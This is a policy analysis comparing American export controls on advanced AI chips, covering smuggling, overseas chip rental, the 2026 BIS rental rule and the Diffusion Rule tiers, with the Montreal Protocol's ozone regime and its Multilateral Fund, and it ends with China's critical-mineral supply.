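Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them. As of 5 December 2026 it was not law, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed on 3 December.

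The Chip Security Act would require less than its supporters' talk of tracking suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version would let the Commerce Department rely on periodic audits at the customer's site instead of signal-based checks. The department would have up to a year to introduce the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman objects that customers can prepare for inspections unless they are random or at very short notice. This is a good objection, although officials could still choose to make the visits random.

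The bill's approach would take time to reach most chips, but perhaps less than expected. If the world's stock of AI computing power keeps doubling every nine months, chips that exist when a requirement begins will make up about a quarter of that computing power 18 months later. Older chips would still matter to a buyer who can't get new ones.

### Could anything do the atmosphere's job?

Air samples can reveal CFC emissions because the molecules spread around the world and nobody can stop them. Chips in use give off mainly heat, which doesn't identify who made the chips.

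Electricity use is the most obvious thing to measure. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling need about 1.4 kilowatts, so 140,000 of them would use nearly 200 megawatts. A single site of that size is hard to hide because satellite images show the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate the capacity of large American data centres. But 20 sites of 10 megawatts each would look like ordinary data centres. Even at a large Chinese site, satellite images don't show whether the power is going to smuggled Nvidia chips or to Huawei chips, which are legal there.

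The closest equivalent to the CFC-11 calculation would be an account of the whole supply chain, in which

missing chips = chips made − chips found in known data centres − chips scrapped or in storage

Outside estimates of the number of chips are too rough to detect smuggling. A 5 per cent error in Epoch AI's total of 15 million H100-equivalents would be 750,000, more than five times the median estimate of smuggling in 2024. Nvidia and TSMC could supply an exact total, and a register of serial numbers could give an exact count of the chips in data centres, if data centres had to report what they hold and inspectors checked a random sample. The proposed treaty to monitor all chip production would need something similar. Such a register would show which chips had gone missing and who last had them, but not where they were now.

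Verification would also depend on honest reports, and the two regimes differ most on this point. A country that tells the Implementation Committee it has missed a target usually gets advice, time and perhaps money. A Chinese company that reported its smuggled chips would expose its suppliers to prosecution and would probably lose any access it still had to American chips. The Chinese government has not promised to keep those chips out, so it has no duty to report them, and American officials need its consent to inspect anything in China. By contrast, China accepted the ozone treaty's limits as a member, so other governments had standing to ask about CFC-11 in Shandong.

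The countries in between have more mixed interests. "We do not want Singapore to be used and abused as a conduit", its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said of the Megaspeed case. BIS has warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The warning gives their governments a reason to cooperate with American investigators, but also some reason not to look too hard for violations that nobody has noticed yet. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed broke Singaporean law, which differs from America's export controls.

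## Can controlled computing power be reached without buying new chips?

Chinese companies get much of their American computing power without smuggling. They rent chips that stay in other countries, which was mostly legal until November 2026, and keep using chips they bought before the controls covered them.

### Why a chip can work at a distance

A refrigerant cools only the machine that contains it, so users need the chemical itself. An AI chip can be used remotely because its inputs and outputs are data, which can travel over a cable. The training text for a run of 10 trillion tokens, at four bytes each, fills 40 terabytes, which a connection of 10 gigabits a second can carry in about nine hours. If the finished model has 100 billion parameters stored at one byte each, sending it back takes 80 seconds. Most of the traffic in a training run is between chips inside the data centre, so it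 doesn't have to cross that connection.

Customers can also use chips abroad without connecting to them remotely. *Beyond the Matrix*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Chinese engineers had carried hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and trained models there on chips they could not have imported into China.

The ozone negotiators faced a similar problem with goods made using CFCs but not containing them. A country that imported circuit boards washed in CFC-113 benefited from the chemical without importing any. This did the treaty limited harm because the CFC-113 counted toward the consumption limit of the country that washed the boards. The chip controls set no such limit on a country that hosts a data centre. When a Malaysian data centre trains a model for a Chinese developer, the work doesn't count against either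 country's allowance, and no one can tell from the model where the chips were.

### Renting in Southeast Asia

In the usual arrangement, which TechSpot describes, a company from a permitted country buys Nvidia chips, installs them in a data centre abroad and sells access to a Chinese developer. Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026) reports that Chinese data centre operators are also expanding in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. But since 2023 they have needed a licence to buy the best American chips even for sites outside China, so it was simpler to let a foreign company own the chips.

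*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives several examples of Chinese companies reaching controlled computing power without buying the chips. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data centre. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, which have the computing power of about 38,000 H100s. Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Much of the region's capacity will go to Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

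Companies do the demanding work of training on rented chips overseas and serve their users from data centres in China. People in the industry call this "train abroad, run at home", according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The article says renting was mostly lawful as long as a company did not hide its owners behind a shell company or move the chips to China.

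The practice drew more attention in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the Chinese developer Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a cluster of Nvidia chips in Thailand. Within weeks, BIS was reviewing how Chinese companies rent such chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### How much do they rent?

Cloud companies don't publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, so King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated upper and lower limits. Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 4 million of these went to China or to companies that don't rent out chips, and American AI laboratories use another 5 million. After a further deduction for smaller buyers, about 9 million were left for anyone to rent, which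 is the upper limit. The lower limit is about 670,000, the total of the Chinese rentals that journalists have reported.

King thinks the true figure is near the lower one. ChinaTalk's analysts ran a simulation and got about a million, which would increase China's computing power by at least 80 per cent.

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, published a forecast in October 2026. The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) gives the figures below in millions of H100-equivalents.

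| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| All computing power available to Chinese AI companies | 4.6 | 8.8 |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Rented share | 22% | 32% |

The institute itself puts the current rented share at 24 per cent, presumably because the million is a rounded figure, and attributes another 22 per cent to smuggled chips. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the institute expects American-designed chips to supply about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. The forecast assumes that the trends before the November 2026 rule continue, so it shows how much supply the rule could remove.

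### From the buyer's headquarters to the user's

The first controls, in October 2022, depended mainly on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still order one. BIS closed that route with a rule that took effect on 17 November 2023. Sellers then needed a licence to export advanced chips to any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

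In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the headquarters test for the more powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether the headquarters test still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that it did. Genuine data-centre operators who otherwise obeyed the rules could keep using the chips they had "until further notice". The guidance covered Chinese companies that obtained chips, but not those that rented time on chips owned by others.

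The November 2026 rule covers renting. It requires a licence for chips that the seller knows are going to a foreign data centre that gives companies from China or the other listed places access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). Indirect access counts, so the rule also applies when a middleman rents the chips and sublets them. BIS decides applications case by case.

Morrison Foerster explains that linked data centres count together towards the limit, so an operator that gives a Chinese customer 8 million TPP at each of two networked sites exceeds it. The rule also applies when an operator changes how it uses its chips. An operator that imported chips to serve a European bank needs a licence before switching that capacity to a large Chinese customer, even if it bought the chips second-hand.

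Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one face "future export restrictions". BIS can't easily remove chips from a data centre in Malaysia, but it can block the operator from getting the next generation. This threat is strong only for operators that plan to expand.

The rule has two exemptions. Recommendation systems for shops and social media don't count towards the limit, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thinks they pose less of a threat. American-headquartered companies operating in the five countries that BIS named as diversion risks (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) are exempt from the licence requirement for those destinations, but they still need a licence to serve large Chinese customers from there.

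The table shows how the rules treat some typical deals, each involving 5,000 H100s.

| Deal | Licence before November 2023? | From November 2023? | From November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary buys the chips | No | Yes | Yes |
| A Malaysian company buys them and rents them all to a Chinese developer | No | No | Yes |
| An American company does the same in Malaysia | No | No | Yes |
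| A Malaysian company buys them for Malaysian customers | No | No | Yes |
| An American company installs them in Malaysia for Malaysian customers | No | No | No, but the exporter reports the sale |
| An American company rents them from Texas to a Chinese developer | No | No | No |

BIS also makes claims in the rule about whether earlier rentals were lawful, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, so its details may change.

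### Rental inside the United States

Critics most often mention the gap in the last row of the table. Selling a chip to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent, so BIS has little power over what happens to the chip there. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. They would find plenty of capacity, since by King's count American cloud companies have about 80 per cent of the advanced AI computing power sold since 2022.

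Chinese companies have probably preferred Southeast Asia so far because American agencies can watch them more easily in the United States. American law lets the government collect information about foreigners abroad from American cloud companies. Tan sees this as a possible reason to leave some access open, because the surveillance might show how advanced Chinese developers are. But many cloud companies say they don't monitor what customers run, and a Chinese developer that expected surveillance would be unlikely to run its most sensitive work there.

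The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS close this gap by treating remote access to a controlled chip as an export, even when the chip is in the United States. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but it was still pending in the Senate in August. The House had passed an earlier version in 2024, which stalled in the Senate. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) reports that in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill. Even if the Act passes, BIS will have to write rules before anything changes for cloud companies.

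Other gaps concern what a data-centre operator can know about its customers. A Chinese developer can rent through a shell company, disguise its location or divide a training run among several unconnected sites, each below the limit. The exemption for recommendation systems is also hard to police. ByteDance needs chips both to choose videos for TikTok users and to train language models, and the same chips can do either. An operator that doesn't look at its customers' work has to rely on what they say they are using the chips for.

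Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, disagrees that the rule is too loose, saying the limit is so low that it covers almost any AI data centre. It does cover the ones in Tan's examples, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips are more than seven times the limit and Tencent's 15,000 are 50 times the limit.

### What the rule might cost Chinese developers

Early reports suggest that the rule has had an effect. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by 정. The day after the rule took effect, Damac, a United Arab Emirates company that has supplied Alibaba with Nvidia computing power, cancelled a $49 million land purchase in Malaysia. Moonshot expects the time between its main models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to chips abroad, though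 it has an interest in saying so. Existing data centres still have until February to get licences.

The Institute for Progress forecast gives an upper limit on the effect of losing foreign rentals. If Chinese companies lost all of them and replaced none, they would have 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of the forecast 8.8 million. That is 32 per cent less, but still 30 per cent more than a year earlier. At the forecast rate of growth, the loss would set them back about seven months.

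*Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that specialises in China, looks further ahead. It compares strict enforcement with a deal in which Chinese companies rent computing power from the big American cloud companies. The table shows the computing power the United States would have as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

| | 2027 | 2030, if China makes few chips | 2030, if China makes many |
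|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Strict enforcement in this study also includes stopping smuggling and withdrawing the H200 licences, so rental accounts for only part of the difference. By 2030 the result depends at least as much on how many chips China can make. Strict enforcement with a successful Chinese chip industry leaves the same fivefold gap as open rental with a weak Chinese industry.

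### Chips that are already in China

Export rules don't take back chips that Chinese companies bought legally. Nvidia could sell China its A100 until October 2022, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, and afterwards it sold the weaker versions that each set of rules still allowed. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts legal deliveries in 2024 at roughly a million Nvidia chips. If those were all H20s, their combined TPP equalled that of only about 150,000 H100s, though they run models much better than that figure suggests. H200s sold under the 2026 licences will add to the stock, with a limit of 75,000 per customer, King reports.

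These chips can still do serious work. In 2021 the hedge fund that later founded DeepSeek built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. By TPP that equals about 3,200 H100s, enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 model in five to ten weeks. (The longer time allows for the A100's inability to use the 8-bit format in which DeepSeek did much of the training.)

Older legal purchases probably supply less than a quarter of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself. Legal purchases and domestic production therefore came to about 1.2 million, and legal imports were only part of that. The 1.2 million is 26 per cent of the Institute for Progress's total for what Chinese companies can use at the end of 2026, and 14 per cent of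 its total for a year later.

Old chips could keep working for years. Cloud companies usually spread the cost of a server over five or six years. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days in 2024, faulty chips and their memory interrupted the work roughly 200 times. Even if every fault had ruined a chip, Meta would lose about 8 per cent of its chips a year at that rate, and two-thirds would still work after five years. Technicians can repair many faulty chips, and Reuters reported in 2025 that about a dozen small companies in Shenzhen specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips.

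Companies usually retire a chip because of its electricity use before it breaks. An A100 uses about three times as much power as a B200 for the same 16-bit arithmetic, so an American company with a limited power supply has good reason to replace it. A Chinese company with plenty of power and little access to new chips will keep it running. The controls therefore probably lengthen the working life of chips that reached China before the controls took effect.

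### Why old CFCs drained away

The Montreal Protocol also did not restrict existing stocks, which specialists call banks. It limited the production of new CFCs but did not require owners to collect and destroy those already in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 2020 Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in *Nature Communications* that leaks from the remaining banks would delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer by about six years.

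The banks shrank anyway, because equipment leaks and people eventually scrap it, though the escaping gas damaged the ozone layer. A bank that loses 10 per cent a year halves in less than seven years. Foam holds its gas much longer, and a bank that loses 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to halve. Mechanics could recover and reuse some CFCs, but a little escaped each time, and new equipment no longer needed CFCs.

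Chips don't drain away like this, and their owners can combine them, which owners of old refrigerators could not do. Mixing generations can waste computing power, though. If 1,000 A100s and 1,000 H100s split a training job equally, the H100s sit idle until the A100s finish, and the cluster does the work of about 630 H100s instead of 1,320. Engineers can avoid much of this loss by giving the faster chips more of the work, or by training on the new chips and serving users with the old ones.

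Pooling existing chips matters most if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous model. A twentieth of China's stock of legal and domestically made chips at the end of 2025, or 60,000 H100-equivalents, could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks if its owners brought the chips together and ran them at 40 per cent of peak speed. By contrast, a tenth of the existing CFCs could do only about a tenth of the damage. If the aim is only to keep China behind, the existing chips matter less each year because American developers keep adding new ones much faster.

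## What do countries with restricted access get in return?

Under the Montreal Protocol, developing countries gave up CFCs later than rich countries did, and rich countries paid much of the cost through a shared fund. The American chip controls have never included such a fund. The closest equivalents are the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given most countries a fixed allowance of chips, and more chips in return for security measures, and the deals Washington has negotiated since it dropped the rule.

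### Extra time

An Article 5 country is a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year of the original CFCs and halons, weighted by ozone depletion potential. It had to meet this test when it joined or at some point before 1999, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 5*. In 1986 the United States used about 1.5 kilograms per person and China about 0.04. The test measures past chemical use, not wealth, so Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are all Article 5 countries.

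The limit left plenty of room for growth. At 0.3 kilograms each, China's 1.1 billion people could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, seven times what China used in 1986 and nearly as much as the United States used that year. Later cuts were measured from a country's average use in 1995 to 1997, or from 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower, so a country whose use grew quickly before then started its cuts from a higher level.

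For CFCs and halons the gap became longer than the original ten years, because rich countries brought their own deadlines forward.

| Chemicals | Rich countries stop | Article 5 countries stop |
|---|---|---|
| Halons | 1994 | 2010 |
| CFCs | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl bromide | 2005 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | 2020 | 2030 |

Rich and developing countries both eventually phase out the controlled chemicals, apart from exemptions such as a small amount of HCFCs for servicing old equipment. Countries have agreed only to reduce HFCs, with rich countries keeping 15 per cent of their starting level and most developing countries 20 per cent.

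### How the fund came about

Extra time was not enough for China and India. Third Bit's blog post *Lessons from Ozone* summarises their complaint that rich countries had caused nearly all the damage and were now asking poorer ones to do without the same technology. Development Alternatives, an organisation in New Delhi, argued in a paper for the negotiations that developing countries were reluctant to ratify because they could not afford to comply without disrupting their development. They needed grants on top of existing aid.

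The United States opposed a fund at first. In *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992), Gallagher, who advised an Australian youth delegation at the London meeting, thinks American officials worried less about the sum than about setting a precedent for costlier problems such as climate change. As late as May 1990, they wanted the money to come from existing World Bank resources. They gave way in June. The treaty's new preamble noted that the funds needed for ozone were predictable, which Gallagher reads as an attempt to set ozone apart from global warming.

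Nobody knew what the phase-out would cost. One study put India's costs alone at $1 billion over 20 years, while another estimated that a fund for the whole world would need $240 million to $300 million for its first three years. Countries at the London meeting agreed on $160 million for three years, rising to $240 million if large countries such as China and India joined. China's accession in June 1991 added $40 million.

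Developing countries also got a say in how the money was spent. They hold half the seats on the fund's 14-member Executive Committee, and if members cannot reach consensus, funding decisions need a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. DeSombre reports that at its third meeting the committee rejected every work programme the UN agencies and the World Bank had submitted, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped.

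Article 5 also protects developing countries if they don't receive enough help. It states that their ability to meet their obligations will depend on effective financial help and technology transfer. If a government has taken all practicable steps and still can't comply because that help was inadequate, it may notify the other members. They can't begin non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the case.

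### What the fund pays for

The Multilateral Fund pays "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching away from a controlled chemical. Roughly:

incremental cost = cost of conversion + extra running costs for a limited time − savings

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV* lists eligible costs, including those of new equipment, patents, retraining, and factories that have to close early. Under the annex, assessors should choose the most cost-effective option and avoid counting any cost twice.

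A UN Development Programme (UNDP) budget for converting a plant to hydrocarbon refrigerants in 2023 helped the owner pay for more than the machinery. It set aside $30,660 for installation, inspection, spare parts and start-up; $20,000 for tests and trials; and $163,428 for incremental operating costs, since a converted factory may also pay more for parts and materials at first.

An invented refrigerator factory shows how the deductions work. The owner spends $700,000 on equipment for a flammable refrigerant, of which $100,000 buys extra capacity that has nothing to do with the switch. A new compressor adds $3 to the cost of each refrigerator, but the refrigerant is $1 cheaper. The factory makes 80,000 refrigerators a year, and the fund agrees to cover one year of running costs:

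$600,000 + 80,000 × ($3 − $1) = $760,000

If a company from a rich country owns a quarter of the factory, the fund pays only three-quarters of this amount, or $570,000. The fund also set cut-off dates, and factories built after them to use the old chemicals could not get money for conversion. Otherwise a company could have built a CFC plant just to be paid to convert it.

Paying to convert a factory doesn't guarantee that anyone will buy what the factory makes. China received $75 million, or about $4.2 million a line, to convert 18 air-conditioner production lines to propane, according to *Manufacture of room air conditioners using hydrocarbons* by GIZ, the German development agency. Inside Climate News' *Chinese Factories Want to Make Climate-Friendly Air Conditioners* later found that the lines were making propane units at only 1 per cent of capacity because safety standards in the United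 States and elsewhere restricted the refrigerant.

### What it has spent, and what China received

By 2025 the Multilateral Fund had approved $4.49 billion and paid out $3.90 billion, according to its report *Pioneering environmental change*. It has supported 10,584 projects in 144 countries. By its own count, it has helped end the yearly production and consumption of 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances, weighted by their ozone-depleting potential. The approved funding works out at about $8.80 per weighted kilogram.

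China has been one of the largest recipients. The fund agreed to pay it $62 million in 1997 to give up halons and $150 million in 1999 to close its CFC plants. It added $265 million in 2011 for the first cuts in HCFCs (International Institute for Sustainable Development [IISD], 2011) and up to $385 million in 2013 to end HCFC production by 2030 (IISD, 2013). These four commitments alone total up to $862 million, nearly a fifth of everything the fund has approved.

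The money for phasing out HCFC production comes in stages. The first was worth $95 million over four years. According to UNEP (2013), the fund would check China's progress before awarding more and deduct any interest China earned on the money. China also had to retire unused factory capacity so that it couldn't close one plant and start up an idle one.

Third Bit calls China one of the countries that have kept most consistently to the schedules. That is too generous, given that CFC-11 was made illegally in Shandong and Hebei a few years after the fund paid China to close its CFC plants. But the government had accepted the limit and the money, so it had good reason to act once scientists traced the emissions.

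Donors have become less willing to pay. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new money. The treaty's experts had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The package covers only 41 to 57 per cent of that estimate, although the estimate may have been high and the Ozone Secretariat calls the package adequate.

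### Three tiers of chip access

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. It sorted the world into three groups.

| Tier | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | No national limit |
| Middle | Most other countries | Presumption of approval up to 790 million TPP each, about 50,000 H100s, through 2027; denial above that |
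| Bottom | China and other arms-embargoed countries, and Macau | Presumption of denial for any quantity |

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, describes several exceptions that let a middle-tier country get more. A White House fact sheet gave the quantities as numbers of advanced processors. The table converts these to TPP at 15,800 per processor.

| Route | H100s | TPP | Main condition |
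|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders | 1,700 per buyer a year | 27 million | None on security; the chips don't count towards the national limit |
| Agreement between governments | 50,000 more for the country | 790 million | The country aligns its export controls and technology security with America's |
| National validated end user | Up to 320,000 per company | 5.1 billion | The company meets American security standards |
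| Universal validated end user | No fixed number | No fixed number | The company is based in the top tier and keeps at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power there |

The last route suited American cloud companies. With one authorisation, they could build data centres in many countries, but they could put no more than 7 per cent of their computing power in any one middle-tier country.

Governments in the middle tier objected to being there. Ten European Union members were in the top tier and 17, including Poland and Portugal, were not. The European Commission complained that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The EU is also a single market, in which companies can normally move goods freely between member states, so a limit for Poland but not Germany would have been awkward to apply.

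Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, accepted security standards for data centres but wanted to abolish the numerical limits, arguing that countries unsure of their future supply of American chips would turn to China. Both companies would have lost sales, but an investor planning to run a data centre for ten years would reasonably worry about an allowance that ran only to 2027.

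Defenders replied that the limits were generous and that a country or company could raise them by improving its security. A cluster of 50,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed can finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months, and few middle-tier countries had close to that many chips. A company that wanted more had a clear list of requirements to meet, such as guarding its buildings and checking its customers. Anthropic, which had an interest in staying ahead of Chinese rivals, also supported the rule and suggested letting middle-tier countries with strong safeguards get more chips through agreements with Washington.

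This defence is fair for the company routes but weaker for the tiers. Companies could earn larger allowances, but the rule gave governments no measurable test for moving from the middle tier to the top. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, giving as one reason that "downgrading" dozens of countries "to second-tier status" would damage relations with them.

### Deals in place of tiers

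The end of the rule removed both the limit on countries such as Poland and Switzerland and their incentive to adopt American safeguards. The UAE and Saudi Arabia, however, had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, so they have had to bargain for access.

In May 2025 President Trump and the UAE's president announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, an Emirati technology company, and the rest to American companies operating there. Each year's imports would have been ten times the old national allowance.

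The first approvals for Gulf companies were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. That many GB300s equal nearly 90,000 H100s in 16-bit processing speed, so each company could still buy more than the Diffusion Rule's basic allowance for a whole country.

| Arrangement | What it grants | What it asks |
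|---|---|---|
| UAE deal | Licences for G42 and for American companies' data centres | Investment in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE; protection against diversion |
| Saudi deal | Licences for Humain | Security and reporting requirements, alongside a pledge to invest almost $1 trillion in the United States |
| American AI Exports Program | Government loans, guarantees and diplomatic support for sales of AI systems | Buyers take a package of American chips, models and software; licences still apply |
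| Pax Silica | Cooperation and joint investment in minerals, chips and data centres | Members protect sensitive technology and rely less on suppliers that could coerce them |

President Trump ordered the exports programme in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to put together "full-stack" packages, from chips and data centres to AI models and applications, and offers them federal help to sell these abroad. Buyers might get cheaper credit, which they must repay, whereas the Multilateral Fund mostly gives grants. The programme's main purpose is to get other countries to build on American technology before China can sell them its own.

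Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration that the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and several other countries. The UAE and India have since joined. Membership shows political trust but doesn't entitle a country to any chips. Singapore is a member and one of the five countries for which BIS introduced a new licence requirement in November 2026.

Individual deals let a government negotiate terms that a general rule would never offer, but they favour countries with a lot of money to invest. Kenya, for example, can't promise to build data centres in Texas, however carefully it would guard its chips. Washington can also change the terms of the next licence, so a buyer has less security than a published allowance would have provided.

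### Paying for restraint or ranking by trust

Under the Montreal Protocol, donor countries paid to help others phase out the same ozone-depleting chemicals they were phasing out themselves. With AI chips, the United States receives the money: Gulf buyers promise to invest there, and the US government takes a share of Nvidia's revenue from H200 sales to China. These terms are normal for a sale, but they don't compensate countries for accepting limits.

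The Diffusion Rule rewarded chip buyers for keeping chips away from others. A middle-tier company that met the security standards could train any model it liked. China, the main target, could not get larger quantities by accepting limits of any kind. An equivalent ozone treaty would have let America's allies buy CFCs freely, rationed them for most other countries, and denied China both CFCs and their substitutes.

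The difference makes sense because money to convert a refrigerator factory away from CFCs reduced damage to the ozone layer, while a grant of AI chips would give China more of the AI capability that the US government fears.

The ozone model fits the countries in between better. A Malaysian data centre that turns away large Chinese customers loses rent and pays for customer checks, and both costs would be fairly easy to estimate. Under the November 2026 rule, the data centre bears these costs, and the only consequences the Bureau of Industry and Security mentions for governments are penalties. A fund could pay for inspections and part of the lost rent, which would give those governments a reason to look for violations instead of ignoring them.

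### Access in exchange for limits

In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a bargain closer to the Montreal Protocol's. An international body would certify whether a country properly regulated its civilian AI. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries and could refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Any country could end the restrictions on it by meeting the standard, as non-members of the Montreal Protocol could.

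Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits with other countries that accept the same safeguards, and keep advanced chips from those that don't. The model is Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that promised not to use it for weapons. Technology shared on such terms can still be diverted, as when India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It, described earlier, also offers chips to members that accept monitoring and limits on AI development.

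In 2024, a UN advisory body proposed a global fund to help poorer countries get computing power, data and training. The fund would reduce inequality in access but wouldn't require recipients to limit anything, so it is closer to ordinary development aid than to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund.

Renting out computing power would be safer than handing over chips, because the owner can cut a customer off. A data-centre owner could also release computing time in stages, as the ozone fund does with its payments to China, and stop if inspectors found a forbidden training run.

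The sums would be much larger than for ozone. Renting 50,000 H100s at $2 an hour each costs $876 million a year, more than the Multilateral Fund will have for all developing countries combined over the next three years. Recipients could pay most of this themselves, as Chinese companies already do when they rent chips abroad, because permission to buy might be worth more to them than a discount.

It would be harder to decide how much access to give in return for a given limit. The ozone fund could work from invoices because a converted factory still made refrigerators, and the fund only had to determine how much more they cost. A developer that gives up a large training run loses a model that was never built, which might have been disappointing or worth billions. Negotiators would have to agree on an amount of access without anything like an incremental cost to base it on, and a government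 that thought its military future depended on AI might not accept any amount.

China would also want protection against the United States changing its mind. Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol offers a possible model, since it lets a developing country that doesn't get the promised help ask for relief from its obligations. A similar clause for AI would suspend China's limits if it stopped receiving the promised computing power. That would make the promise more believable, but either side could then end the arrangement by no longer doing its part. China would also keep whatever it had already learned from using the computing power.

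## What can China do in retaliation?

When members of the Montreal Protocol refused to trade CFCs with a country outside it, that country had little to withhold in return. The members made all the CFCs they needed and were giving them up anyway, and no outsider dominated the supply of anything else essential to their industries. An outsider could threaten to keep making its own CFCs, and China and India got a fund partly because other countries took that threat seriously. But carrying out the threat would have harmed the outsider's own people too.

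China supplies most of the world's gallium, germanium and rare earths, which are used in certain chips, weapons and electric motors. It can retaliate by restricting their export, and has done so since 2023, at first mainly in response to the American chip controls.

### What China supplies

| Material | China's share of world supply | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 99% of primary production | Radio and power chips, LEDs, lasers |
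| Germanium | 60% to 92%, depending on the estimate | Optical fibre, infrared lenses, solar cells for satellites |
| Rare earths | 69% of mining, 91% of refining | Magnets, catalysts, lasers, engine coatings |
| Rare-earth magnets | 93% | Electric cars, wind turbines, missiles |
| Antimony | 36% of mining, 63% of refining | Flame retardants, batteries, ammunition |

The gallium figure comes from Schnebele (2026), in *Gallium*, a yearly summary by the US Geological Survey (USGS). The mining shares are calculated from the tonnages in two other USGS summaries, Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths*, and Klochko (2026), in *Antimony*. Most of the other figures come from Wachtmeister (2025), in *China’s mineral export restrictions*, a Swedish report. That report gives 92 per cent for germanium, but Kumar and Kotasthane (2026), in *Lessons from China’s Weaponisation of Critical Minerals*, give about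 60 per cent. Both figures are uncertain because few germanium producers publish their output.

Gallium matters more for weapons and the equipment around AI processors than for the processors themselves. These are made of silicon, so a gallium shortage would not directly stop a foundry from making them. Gallium nitride switches faster than silicon and withstands higher voltages, which suits it to power converters. Schnebele notes that many defence uses of gallium chips have no effective substitute. Germanium raises the refractive index of an optical fibre's core, which keeps the light inside. Among the 17 rare earth metals, dysprosium and terbium help magnets keep their strength when hot, and yttrium goes into the coatings that protect jet engines from heat.

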